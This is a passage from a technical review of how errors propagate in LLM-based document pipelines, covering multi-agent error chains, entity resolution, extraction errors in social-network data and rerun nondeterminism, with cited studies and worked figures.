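These tests compare results with those of a "golden" plan, the same pipeline with the largest model at every step. The golden plan's errors count as correct answers, as with LOTUS's reference model. On 15 queries that the researchers labelled by hand, the golden plan followed the human labels closely but sometimes fell slightly short of the targets. The researchers recommend human labels for high-stakes work, which Stretto can use in place of the golden plan.

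Recall and precision also limit the error in a count, because the reported count divided by the golden plan's count equals recall divided by precision. If recall and precision are both at least 90%, the reported count is between 90% and 111% of the golden plan's. This range applies only to the result as a whole, and the figure for a single site can be much further off.

Another reason to test whole pipelines is that the best version of one step can depend on the next. *Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (Wei, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) describes public defenders who search police reports and trial transcripts for circumstances that lengthen a sentence, such as threatening someone with a firearm. An extraction step that returns short passages may score better on its own, but one that returns more of the surrounding text may give a better final result, because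 the step that combines the passages can use the context to remove duplicates and false positives.

Wei and colleagues built an optimizer for DocETL that tests complete pipelines on sample documents. Across six workloads, its pipelines were on average 27% more accurate than those from Abacus, an optimizer that assembles a pipeline from separately chosen parts. The DocETL optimizer also had many more ways to rewrite a pipeline, so testing the steps together may not account for all of the gain.

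### Errors planted in chains of agents

In the three studies below, researchers planted errors in chains of agents that answer one question at a time, then tracked what happened to those errors. An agent here is a model with an assigned role that passes its text to the next agent. None of the studies tested a pipeline that runs over a document collection, so their rates do not apply to such pipelines.

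Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four agents that write financial reports. A researcher takes figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks the result for consistency without seeing the filings. Using 140 questions from the FinanceBench benchmark, they planted 346 errors in the researcher's output, shifting dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points.

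With GPT-4o-mini in all four roles, the errors became harder to spot as the text passed from one role to the next. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, judged the text without access to the filings and flagged 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output and 50.9% in the final report. A wrong cost figure can lead to a wrong growth rate and then to a sentence about supply chain problems, which a checker has to trace back to find the original mistake.

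Another experiment, using Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), compared different places to put a check. The check used a fixed rule to match numbers and made no model calls.

| Where the check ran | Planted errors that survived | Reports free of planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| After the last agent | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| After each agent's handoff | 16.2% | 68.6% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. Their comparison exaggerates the effect of timing, because no agent came after the final check to correct the errors it detected, so that check could hardly have reduced the number of surviving errors. The experiment does show that early checks can work when an agent acts on them. Even then, in about a third of the cases caught, the check removed the incorrect number but the next agent failed to put in the correct one, which left a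 gap in the report.

The results also show that multiplying the miss rates of individual checks can underestimate how many errors survive. Taken separately, the three checks between agents flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. Singh and Pawar multiply the shares that each check missed (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893) and predict that 10.6% of errors survive, but the measured share was 16.2%. They attribute the gap to changes of format, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B".

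The reported figures suggest a larger problem. The first check alone flagged 75.4% of the errors, and all three together flagged 76.9%. The remaining 23.1% escaped every check, more than twice the share expected if the checks missed errors independently. The measured rate at which errors survived is closer to that prediction, presumably because some unflagged numbers dropped out of the text along the chain.

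Unlike this chain, a document pipeline usually has an extraction step that reads the original document. That step stores an amount as a number in a column, where a later check can compare it with the source. The chain is a better model for pipelines in which one model call summarises another's output, such as a system that writes a summary for each site and then summarises those summaries.

### Later steps that repair errors

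In the unchecked version of Singh and Pawar's chain, 39% of the planted errors were gone by the end. In other experiments, later steps also removed a considerable share of the errors they received, but that share varied widely.

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) used 673 multiple-choice questions on code, logic and school exams to test chains of three agents. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the question after seeing the proposal, and a critic reviews the result. Each agent answers with a letter, so Barrak could check every stage against the answer key. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model whose version the paper gives inconsistently.

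Barrak reports that the vast majority of unrecoverable failures began with a flawed first plan, but gives no figure for the share. The rule for assigning blame also favours this result, because the planner gets the blame whenever the planner, the executor and the final answer are all wrong, even if the question was too hard for every model in the chain.

In Barrak's data, later agents often corrected a wrong first answer. On the exam questions, GPT-4o gave a wrong first answer in 213 of 526 cases, but the two chains it started got only about 84 final answers wrong. Later agents must therefore have corrected at least 129 of the 213, or 61%. For the logic questions, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 26 corrections out of 162 wrong first answers, or 16%. Agents also turned a right answer into a wrong one in 0.25% to 1.9% of cases, depending on the model and role.

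The effect of an error depends heavily on how many agents receive it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six arrangements of agents, including simple sequences, votes and debates, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used three Qwen models, one from 2024 and two from 2026. An error in the input that all agents share lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while an error given to a single agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points.

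Part of that resilience comes from redundancy, because in a vote or a debate other agents still have a clean input. In a pipeline that filters, extracts and counts, no other step recovers a dropped report. The closest equivalent to a shared error in such a pipeline is an ambiguous instruction or an outdated source file, which affects every call that uses it. Some of the arrangements also started with low accuracy. One built on the 2024 model answered only 34% of questions correctly before any error was added, and an error cannot lower the score on a question the system already got wrong.

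Yu and colleagues also tried to predict the effect on the whole system from measurements of single agents. They measured how strongly each agent's output changes when its input contains an error, then combined these responses along the path. In the simplest case, with one kind of error and one path, the responses multiply:

> change in the final output = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₖ × change in the first input

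An agent with a response *m* below 1 dampens the error, and one with *m* above 1 amplifies it. Three agents in a row with responses of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 would pass on a fifth of the original error. *m* is better suited than accuracy to being multiplied across steps, because it measures how a faulty input affects a step's output.

The full model allows for four kinds of error and for branching paths. It ranked the test conditions well, with a rank correlation of about 0.84 between predicted and measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a model that ignored the intermediate steps. It was only slightly better at estimating the size of the effects, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler model. Across the ten subject areas of the accompanying benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, the average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. Such a model could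 help an analyst find the step most worth fixing, but it could not estimate the margin of error on a count.

### Confidence scores that change meaning

In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) survey research on tracking errors by passing a confidence score along with each reply. They find that the score's meaning can change along the way, even if the number stays the same. What the score refers to can change, as can its form, its user and the decision that depends on it.

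One example is an assistant that answers staff questions about purchasing rules. The model scores its confidence in a single draft answer. The system uses that score to decide whether to ask a human, then shows the human a warning that the policy documents may not cover the case. Later, an auditor may read a log of these warnings as evidence on whether the assistant should stay in use. A score that is good enough to pick out answers for review may be a poor basis for deciding whether to keep the assistant.

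Xia and colleagues warn that a later model may treat an earlier model's local score as ground truth. Their survey describes how this can happen but does not measure how often.

The simplest way for a document pipeline to lose information about uncertainty is to filter reports by score and then drop the scores. Suppose 1,000 reports each receive a score of 0.6 for describing a stuck valve. If the scores are well calibrated, about 60% of these reports, or 600, describe the fault. A filter that keeps everything above 0.5 passes all 1,000 to the next step, and the code counts 1,000 matches. Adding up the scores would have given 600, but the filter's output doesn't include them. If the system instead keeps the score in a column headed "confidence", a reader may think the 0.6 applies to the site or repair cost in the same row, which the model extracted in a separate call and never scored.

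## Errors in deciding which records name the same entity

A count of people, firms or sites depends on entity resolution, which means deciding which names refer to the same one. Suppose a set of complaint files concerns two officers, John Smith and Jane Smith. John has 12 complaints and appears as "Officer Smith" in five, "J. Smith" in four and "Sgt. John Smith" in three. Jane has four complaints, all under her full name.

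| How the system groups the names | Officers counted | Complaints per officer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 2 | 12 and 4 |
| John's three names kept apart | 4 | 5, 4, 3 and 4 |
| John and Jane treated as one person | 1 | 16 |
| John's "J. Smith" complaints given to Jane | 2 | 8 and 8 |

A false split treats one person as several. It raises the number of officers and divides that person's complaints among them, so a search for officers with ten or more complaints would miss John. A false merge treats several people as one. It lowers the number of officers and creates an officer with 16 complaints, a third more than any real officer has.

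The last grouping contains both mistakes, but the number of officers is correct. John is still missing a third of his complaints, and Jane has twice as many as she should. The complaints add up to 16 in every row, so checking the total would not reveal any of these errors.

### How one wrong answer spreads

Comparing every pair among 100 records takes 4,950 questions. Systems avoid most of them by using transitivity. If A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C, and if A matches B but B does not match C, then A does not match C. When all 100 records belong to one person and the model makes no mistakes, 99 questions are enough to decide all 4,950 pairs.

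Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, show how one wrong answer from the model can lead to two wrong decisions. Suppose records A, B and C all refer to John. The model correctly matches A with B but wrongly answers that B and C are different. The system then infers that A and C are different too, without asking the model. These three decisions are consistent with each other. If the system had asked about A and C and received the right answer, the contradiction among the three answers would have signalled an error.

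To see how far an error can spread, take *m* records of one person and a system that treats every answer as final. Draw a line between two records whenever the system has to ask about them. If all the answers are right, the lines form a tree, which connects all the records with *m* − 1 lines and no loops. A wrong "different" on one line breaks the tree into a group of *k* records and a group of *m* − *k*, and the system separates every record in one group from every record in the other:

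> wrongly separated pairs = *k*(*m* − *k*)

With 100 records, a break at the edge of the tree cuts off one record and separates 99 pairs, while a break in the middle separates 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, just over half of the total. A lone wrong answer about a pair outside the tree does no harm, because the system never queries that pair.

Both breaks turn one person into two, so either one makes the count of distinct people too high by one. Their effects on complaint tallies are very different. An officer with 100 complaints, one per record, keeps 99 of them after the first break but only 50 after the second.

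### The order of the questions

The shape of the tree depends on the order in which the system asks about pairs. Two records stay together if every answer on the path between them is right, so a longer path gives more chances for an error to separate them. If each answer has a small, independent probability ε of being wrong, the expected share of wrongly separated pairs is roughly ε times the average path length.

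One option is to compare a single record with all the others first. Any two records are then linked by a chain of at most two comparisons. Gui and Shen prove that no other fixed order does better when errors are rare. With a random order, the length of the average chain grows with the cube root of the number of records.

Another common choice is to start with the most similar pairs, but this can produce long chains in which each record is linked to one that looks slightly different. The analysis treats records as points in space, with similar records close together. If the points lie on a line, the tree is a single chain, which is the worst possible shape.

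| Order | Average path, 100 records | Growth with *m* records |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed record first | 1.98 | Stays below 2 |
| Random | About 9.7 | *m*^(1/3) |
| Most similar first, points on a plane | About 16.5 | At least (*m*/log *m*)^(1/2) |
| Most similar first, points on a line | 33.7 | (*m* + 1)/3 |

Gui and Shen also simulated higher error rates for the first two orders, using 100 records of one entity. With 1% of answers wrong, the fixed-record order wrongly separated 1.9% of pairs and the random order 8.2%. With 10% wrong, they separated 17.4% and 45.8%. The path-length rule would have predicted about 97% for the random order at the 10% error rate, which is too high because several errors on the same path can separate a pair only once.

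### Tests on the Cora citations

Cora is a collection of bibliographic citations in which many records describe the same paper. Gui and Shen took 23 papers with at least 20 records each and asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, whether each pair of records for a given paper described the same paper. The right answer was always "same", and the model got 6.6% of the 62,423 pairs wrong. They then replayed the stored answers in each of the three orders.

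| Order | Pairs wrongly separated | Wrong answers on the tree's lines |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed record first | 8.1% | 8.4% |
| Random | 15.3% | 8.6% |
| Most similar first | 5.7% | 2.2% |

Starting with the most similar pairs gave the lowest figure, although in theory it can be the worst of the three orders. The theory assumes that every answer is equally likely to be wrong, but the real model made fewer mistakes on pairs that looked alike. Those pairs make up the tree in this order, so its lines were much less likely to break.

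To check this explanation, Gui and Shen shuffled the wrong answers among the pairs within each paper, keeping their number the same. Before the shuffle, the most-similar-first order produced 0.85 wrongly separated pairs per wrong answer, compared with 1.37 for the fixed-record order. Afterwards it produced 3.48, compared with 1.73, so its advantage had come entirely from which pairs had the wrong answers.

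Even without the shuffle, the data are too uncertain to show which of these two orders is better. The difference is 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9.6 points in favour of most-similar-first to 6.0 points against it. The fixed-record order's lead over the random order is more certain, at 7.2 points with an interval of 1.4 to 18.7.

These results come from one dataset and one small model. A second small model answered "different" almost every time, so the order had no effect. In a second dataset, each entity had only two records, so an error on one pair could not affect others. A stronger model would presumably make fewer errors, possibly on different pairs.

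The assumption of independent errors is especially doubtful for the fixed-record order, because every early question involves the same record. If that record says only "J. Smith", the model has little information for any of the 99 comparisons, and many of them may be wrong for the same reason. Starting from the most complete record would be a sensible precaution.

### False merges

The Cora test above could only produce false splits, since all the records in each run described one paper. Suppose instead that there are many officers with ten records each, and the system compares each new record with the first record of every existing group. One wrong "same" answer puts a record into another officer's group. The record is then wrongly joined to that officer's ten records and separated from the other nine records of the correct officer, which makes 19 wrong pairs.

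Gui and Shen prove that a single false merge affects only the two entities involved, however many others there are. But as with joins, non-matching pairs usually far outnumber matching ones, so there are many more opportunities for a false merge than for a missed match. The proof also covers only one wrong answer at a time, and several together can affect more than two entities.

In a further test, the researchers put the Cora papers into six groups of three or four similar ones, with 36,151 pairs of records. The fixed-record order produced 2,603 wrong pairs, most-similar-first 2,759 and random 3,347. But most-similar-first wrongly merged the most pairs, 1,727 compared with 1,414 for the fixed-record order, because it also brings forward similar records from different papers. An order that looks safe when all the records belong to one entity may therefore be riskier in a real collection,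 where two people can have nearly identical entries.

### Names that a model extracts from text

A document pipeline often needs a model to extract names before it can match them, and the model's mistakes can create people who do not exist. Cai and O'Connor (2025), in *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, measured this using 15 social registers, books that list members of local elites and their clubs. The registers covered Denver in 1931, 13 areas of the southern United States in 1951 and Rhodesia in 1963.

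Four text-recognition systems (Google Document AI, Amazon Textract, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet) turned the scanned pages into text. Seven language models, all since superseded, then listed which person belonged to which club. They were Gemini 1.5, Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. The researchers compared each resulting network of people and clubs with a labelled version of the same register.

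Most of the networks contained too many names. The table gives the excess for four of the models, as a range across the four text-recognition systems.

| Model | Denver | Tennessee | Rhodesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 3% to 6% | 1% to 2% | −5% to 6% |
| GPT-4o | 2% to 8% | 6% to 7% | −9% to 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% to 20% | 32% to 40% | 22% to 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15% to 33% | 60% to 64% | 79% to 123% |

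A negative figure means the network lost more names than it gained. The researchers had standardised punctuation and abbreviations with simple rules but did not use a model to match the remaining variants, so matching them later could have corrected some of the excess.

How much entity resolution could repair depends on the kind of error. Cai and O'Connor inspected 280 false memberships from each of three registers. In Denver, 73% involved a misspelt name, which entity resolution might match with the correct one. Another 19% ran two names together. In Tennessee, 49% substituted a person or club from elsewhere in the network for the correct one. Entity resolution cannot correct these errors because the substituted names are genuine.

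Errors affected some later analyses much more than others. The researchers grouped the networks by F1, which combines precision and recall, measured here on individual memberships. Even when F1 was at least 0.92, the number of disconnected groups was on average 47% too high, while the average number of clubs per person was only 1% too low. With F1 between 0.40 and 0.76, the errors were 270% and 7%. A misspelt person linked only to a misspelt club adds a disconnected group to the network but barely changes the average number of clubs per person.

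Cai and O'Connor suggest an F1 of about 0.92 as a rough guide, because above that level the average error in most of their measures was less than 8%. An analyst should still check the particular measure, since the average error in the size of individual clubs, for example, was 15% even above that level.

### Why simulated errors gave the wrong picture

Labelling a whole network by hand is expensive, so researchers often add artificial errors to a correct network and measure what changes. Cai and O'Connor tested this method by giving simulated networks the same precision and recall as the real extractions and comparing the effects. These are the average results for F1 between 0.40 and 0.76. Density is the share of all possible person–club memberships that are present.

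| Source of errors | Density | Number of disconnected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real extraction | −35% | +270% |
| Memberships added and removed at random | +25% | +4% |
| Misspellings that create new names | −66% | +1,539% |

Simulating extraction errors by randomly changing memberships produced a density error in the wrong direction. The simulation kept the list of people and clubs fixed, so adding false memberships made the network denser. Real extraction also added false names, which increased the number of possible memberships much faster than the number of actual ones and so made the network less dense.

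The misspelling simulation showed the correct direction of the effect but exaggerated its size. It gave every misspelt membership a new, unique name, whereas real errors were mixed and some added no new names. Cai and O'Connor say the simulation exaggerated the effect on every measure by more than four times, but their own figures show a smaller exaggeration for several measures, including density, for which the effect was about doubled.

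As in the Cora test, the number of errors was not enough to predict the damage. An analyst who tests a pipeline by adding random errors to a clean dataset may match the real error rate and still misjudge how much the errors affect the final figures.

### Repairs that compare several records at once

Some newer systems do not rely on a chain of separate yes-or-no answers. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLM-CER, which gives the model about nine records at once and asks it to sort them into groups. The system then picks one record to represent each group, puts these representatives into new sets and repeats the process until nothing more can be merged.

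The researchers score the results with the FP-measure, the harmonic mean of purity and inverse purity. Purity is the share of records that belong to the most common true entity in their group, and false merges lower it. Inverse purity is the share of records placed in the group that holds the most records of their true entity, and false splits lower it. Because the measure combines the two, it does not show whether a count is too high or too low. In the example of the two officers, treating John and Jane as one person halves the number of officers but scores 0.86, while giving Jane four of John's complaints leaves the number right but scores 0.75.

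With GPT-4o-mini, grouping records did slightly better than asking about pairs. The FP-measure rose from 0.67 to 0.71 on Cora, from 0.78 to 0.79 on the Alaska product listings, and from 0.60 to 0.63 on a set of geographical records. The larger benefit was the reduction in model calls, which fell from about 30,000 to 280 on Cora.

LLM-CER also checks each grouping by comparing embeddings. If any record is more similar to records in another group than to those in its own, the system rejects the grouping and builds a new set. Fu and colleagues report that this check raised the FP-measure by up to 75% and running time by about 10%. Because the check relies on similarity, it could reject a correct grouping when two different people have almost identical records. An undetected mistake can still spread, because a wrong decision about a group's representative moves the whole group.

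Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution*, use agreement among neighbouring records to decide which records name the same entity. Their system, Alper, links each record to the ones most similar to it and gives every record its own label. In each round, a record takes the label with the most support among its neighbours if that support is strong enough, so it can still get the right label despite one bad link. When the neighbours' labels disagree and the budget allows, Alper gives a language model the record alongside candidates from different groups, usually three, and the model picks a match or answers that none fits.

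Wang and colleagues compared Alper with LLM-CER and with BatchER, which puts several pairwise questions into each prompt. All three used GPT-5-Mini with the same spending limit. These are the FP-measures, as percentages, on four of the eight datasets.

| Dataset | BatchER | LLM-CER | Alper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 78.5 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| Census | 62.8 | 71.6 | 82.2 |
| Song | 63.4 | 79.7 | 91.1 |
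| Movies | 43.8 | 58.6 | 64.7 |

Alper scored highest on all eight datasets. Without the neighbourhood step, its score fell by about 8 points on Cora and 7 on Movies, so agreement among neighbours accounts for part of the gain. Its lead over LLM-CER may also come partly from spending more. On Census, LLM-CER ran out of candidates to compare after spending $0.32 of the $0.50 available.

The scores also depend on the set-up. In the two papers' separate tests, LLM-CER's FP-measure on Cora was 71% with GPT-4o-mini and 84.5% with the newer GPT-5-Mini, but on Alaska it was 79% with GPT-4o-mini and 75% with GPT-5-Mini. A published score therefore poorly predicts how either system would do on new records.

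A score of 64.7% on Movies means many records are in the wrong group. When the model picks a match, Alper links the record to every member of the chosen group and gives those links a high weight, so a wrong pick can influence many later decisions. Wang and colleagues note that cheaper models allow more questions for the same money but are more likely to spread errors.

Comparing names alone cannot separate two entities recorded under the same name. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles. To avoid duplicates, their pipeline standardises spelling, compares embeddings and, when two entries are very similar, asks a model to compare the opening words of their articles. This lets it merge "Oxford University" with "University of Oxford", but it also merges two places that both appear only as "Dresden", which the researchers list as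 a known limitation. Two officers who both appear only as "J. Smith" would be merged in the same way unless the system also compared something else, such as their badge numbers.

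## Experiments that repeat the same run

In the Cora test, Gui and Shen collected the model's answers once and replayed them in three orders. If they had called the model again for each order, some answers would probably have changed, even with the same records, prompt, model and settings. This variation between identical runs is called rerun variance.

### Why identical requests get different replies

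A language model writes one token at a time. For each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When a setting called temperature is above zero, the system draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, and a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. At zero, the system always takes the most probable token. Even then, the same prompt often produces different replies because of rounding.

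Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1,004, rounds that to 1,000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model's scores come from very long sums, so changing the order of the additions changes the scores slightly.

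The order in which a server adds numbers depends on other people's requests. The server processes many requests together in a batch, and its software splits long sums among processor cores in a way that depends on the size of the batch. Batch size varies with the load on the server, which users cannot see or control. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, identifies this as the main reason identical requests can produce different outputs. The lab also repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a parallel processor and got exactly the same result each time, which is evidence against the more common explanation that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order.

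A tiny change in the scores usually doesn't change which token scores highest, but it can when two tokens nearly tie. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) imagine a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", with a probability of 0.500 for "eggs" and 0.499 for "butter". A rounding difference can reverse the two, and the rest of the text then follows from a different word. The stuck-valve filter outputs a single word, so if "yes" and "no" nearly tie, a rounding difference can reverse the whole answer.

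Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025, at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to calculations whose order does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical.

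That is strong evidence about the cause, but the 80 completions are a poor guide to how often a filter would change its answer. Both versions of the birthplace are correct, and each completion had 1,000 tokens in which to diverge, while the filter's reply is a single token.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary across repeated runs. They ran four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters 50 times on multiple-choice questions, processing each question with others in batches of 2 to 16. About 90% of the token probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01% across the runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large variations occurred where the probability was between about 0.2 and 0.8.

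The underlying scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, and softmax accounts for the difference. With two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes the probability *p* of one of them by

> change in *p* ≈ *p*(1 − *p*)δ

This is 0.25δ when *p* is 0.5 but only 0.01δ when *p* is 0.99. An analyst could look for fragile replies in a single run by recording the probability of "yes" for each report and listing those near 0.5. However, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *GYROval* that commercial services rarely reveal these probabilities. The method may also fail for a model that reasons at length before it answers, because the final "yes" can look almost certain even if it depended on a near-even choice early in the reasoning.

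The variations were about the same on four types of processor and for models of very different sizes, but they grew with batch size. Fu, Martínez and colleagues ran each model on a single processor, so a large hosted model that runs on many processors may vary more.

### Random sampling and model updates

At temperatures above zero, the random draw usually adds far more variation than rounding does. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, can reproduce them if everything else stays the same. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, note that a seed usually can't remove the effects of batching on a service that someone else runs.

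*Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) describes five identical runs in which models graded the homework of 23 students. The GPT-5 models required a temperature of at least 1, while GPT-4.1 could run at zero. Between runs, GPT-5 changed 7.9% of its confidence labels on individual questions, GPT-5-mini changed 9.7%, and GPT-4.1 changed none. The models differ in other ways too, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

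A provider can also replace the model behind a name without announcing it. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Such a change can introduce bias. Differences between two runs an hour apart mostly reflect rerun variance, but runs three months apart may have used different models. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with its replies to help users track such changes.

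### Stable totals and unstable lists

Suppose that in each run the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, independently, to each of 500 incident reports, and always gives the same answers to the other 99,500. The variance of the count is 500 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 125, so its standard deviation is about 11. If the filter counts 2,930 reports on average, nearly all runs will land between about 2,908 and 2,952.

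The list of reports is much less stable than the total. Each coin-flip report has a 50% chance of getting different answers in two runs, so the runs disagree on about 250 reports. About 125 drop off the list and about 125 others join it. This matters a great deal to an engineer who sends an inspector to every site on the list, but hardly at all to one who only wants the total.

The same calculation works when reports are not exact coin flips. If report *i* gets a yes with probability *qᵢ*, then

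> variance of the count = Σ *qᵢ*(1 − *qᵢ*)
>
> expected disagreements between two runs = 2 Σ *qᵢ*(1 − *qᵢ*)

An analyst can therefore estimate the scatter of the count from two runs by halving the number of disagreements and taking the square root. With 250 disagreements, that gives √125, or about 11. The estimate assumes that the reports flip independently.

Counts for individual sites are less stable from run to run than totals. If a site has only two reports that might describe a stuck valve, and the model labels each one a stuck valve half the time, the site's count will be zero in a quarter of runs, one in half of them and two in the remaining quarter. In entity resolution, where the model decides which records refer to the same entity, one changed answer can split a group of 100 records into two groups of 50.

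Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, found the same pattern in real data. They asked a model each question in MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ten times and counted its answer as consistent if it chose the same option at least nine times. They set the temperature above zero in every run, so most of the variation came from deliberate sampling.

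| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over ten runs | Consistent answers | Consistent but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 64.5% | 0.2 points | 79% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 61.6% | 0.3 points | 50% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 0.1 points | 98% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 0.1 points | 94% | 16% |

The last two columns are shares of all the questions. At a temperature of 1.0, the smaller Llama model answered half the questions inconsistently, yet its total score barely changed from run to run. The larger model was far more consistent, but it kept giving the same wrong answer on 16% to 18% of the questions.

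Totals are sometimes less steady than this. *PromptResponse* also cites a 2025 study by Atil and colleagues that tested five models on eight tasks, with settings that should have made the replies deterministic. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs. In a large collection, independent flips could not cause a swing that large. Even if all 100,000 replies were coin flips, the standard deviation of the count would be only 158, or 0.16% of the collection. A large jump in such a count therefore suggests that something changed many replies at once, such as a model update or a batch of failed calls.

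### Reruns on annotation and judging

Labelling short texts is closer to what a document pipeline does. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) had models classify 115 uses of the word "like" in transcripts of informal conversation, and repeated the runs at several temperatures. They measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

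Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave identical labels in every run at temperatures of 0 and 0.5, although its labels were of lower quality. GLM-5.1 was 86% to 88% accurate up to a temperature of 1, with a kappa of 0.89 to 0.92. DeepSeek V4 Pro, in a mode that reasons before it answers, had a kappa of only 0.77 to 0.80 over the same range, including at temperature 0. Given the mix of categories in this task, a kappa that low means two runs disagreed on roughly one label in six.

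High temperatures also caused missing answers. At a temperature of 1.5, GLM-5.1 failed on 28 of 345 replies and both DeepSeek runs failed completely, largely because the models no longer produced output in the required format.

The evidence is mixed on whether unstable labels mark texts that are hard to classify. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares ten runs of seven open models at a temperature of 1.0, on 100 texts from each of 14 studies. Labels changed more often in the more difficult studies. But four of the seven models were about as unstable on texts that human annotators disagreed about as on texts they agreed about, so an analyst could not rely on rerunning those models to find ambiguous texts.

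In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, chose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. At a temperature of 1, an average of 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a question differed from its majority verdict on that question. This disagreement was concentrated in a minority of questions. The median across questions was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but each model had eight questions on which the rate exceeded 20%.

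At temperature zero, the averages fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to how the service runs the models. But the experiment shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so the prompts were not identical, and a preference for the first answer could produce the same flips. The answers were also chosen to be close in quality, which makes ties more likely than in an ordinary filter.

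### The dispute over deterministic serving

Thinking Machines Lab argues that users should not accept this variation as harmless noise when engineers can remove it. Removing it makes document analyses easier to test. If two identical runs already disagree on 250 reports, an analyst who changes a word in the prompt can't tell which differences that change caused. With deterministic serving, every changed reply results from the changed prompt.

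Deterministic inference is slower. In the lab's test, a server running Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies in its default mode and 42 seconds in the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on this work, for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Didenko and colleagues put the loss of throughput from such modes at about a third, and note that hosted services don't guarantee determinism. Even on one's own server, a different processor or software version may change the results. An auditor who only wants to reproduce a published count can use the stored replies and doesn't need deterministic inference.

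Joshi and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model assigns probabilities to many possible replies and that showing only one hides how uncertain the model was. At temperature zero on a deterministic server, a report with a 0.51 probability of "yes" gets a "yes" every time, just as a report with a 0.99 probability does. The results of Pinhanez and colleagues support this point. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, consistent answers were right 73% of the time at a temperature of 0.3 and 86% of the time at 1.0. The higher temperature made more of the doubtful answers inconsistent, so the answers that stayed consistent were more reliable.

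Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score. Didenko and colleagues cite an example from Miller in which the expected score on a true/false test rises from 2/3 to 3/4 when the temperature drops from 1 to 0. Those figures fit a test in which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions between 1/3 and 1. Sampling at temperature 1 then gives an average of 2/3. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly when that probability is above 1/2, which is true of three quarters of the questions, and always answers the rest incorrectly. But sampling at a higher temperature can lower scores. In tests by Pinhanez and colleagues, the basic version of Llama 3 8B scored 59% at a temperature of 0.3 and 43% at 1.0.

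The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because most of the objection is to taking a single reply at temperature zero. A deterministic server can also sample at a higher temperature, so an analyst could draw ten replies per report with ten fixed seeds. This would show how much the answers vary and let someone else reproduce all ten.

### What a majority vote can fix

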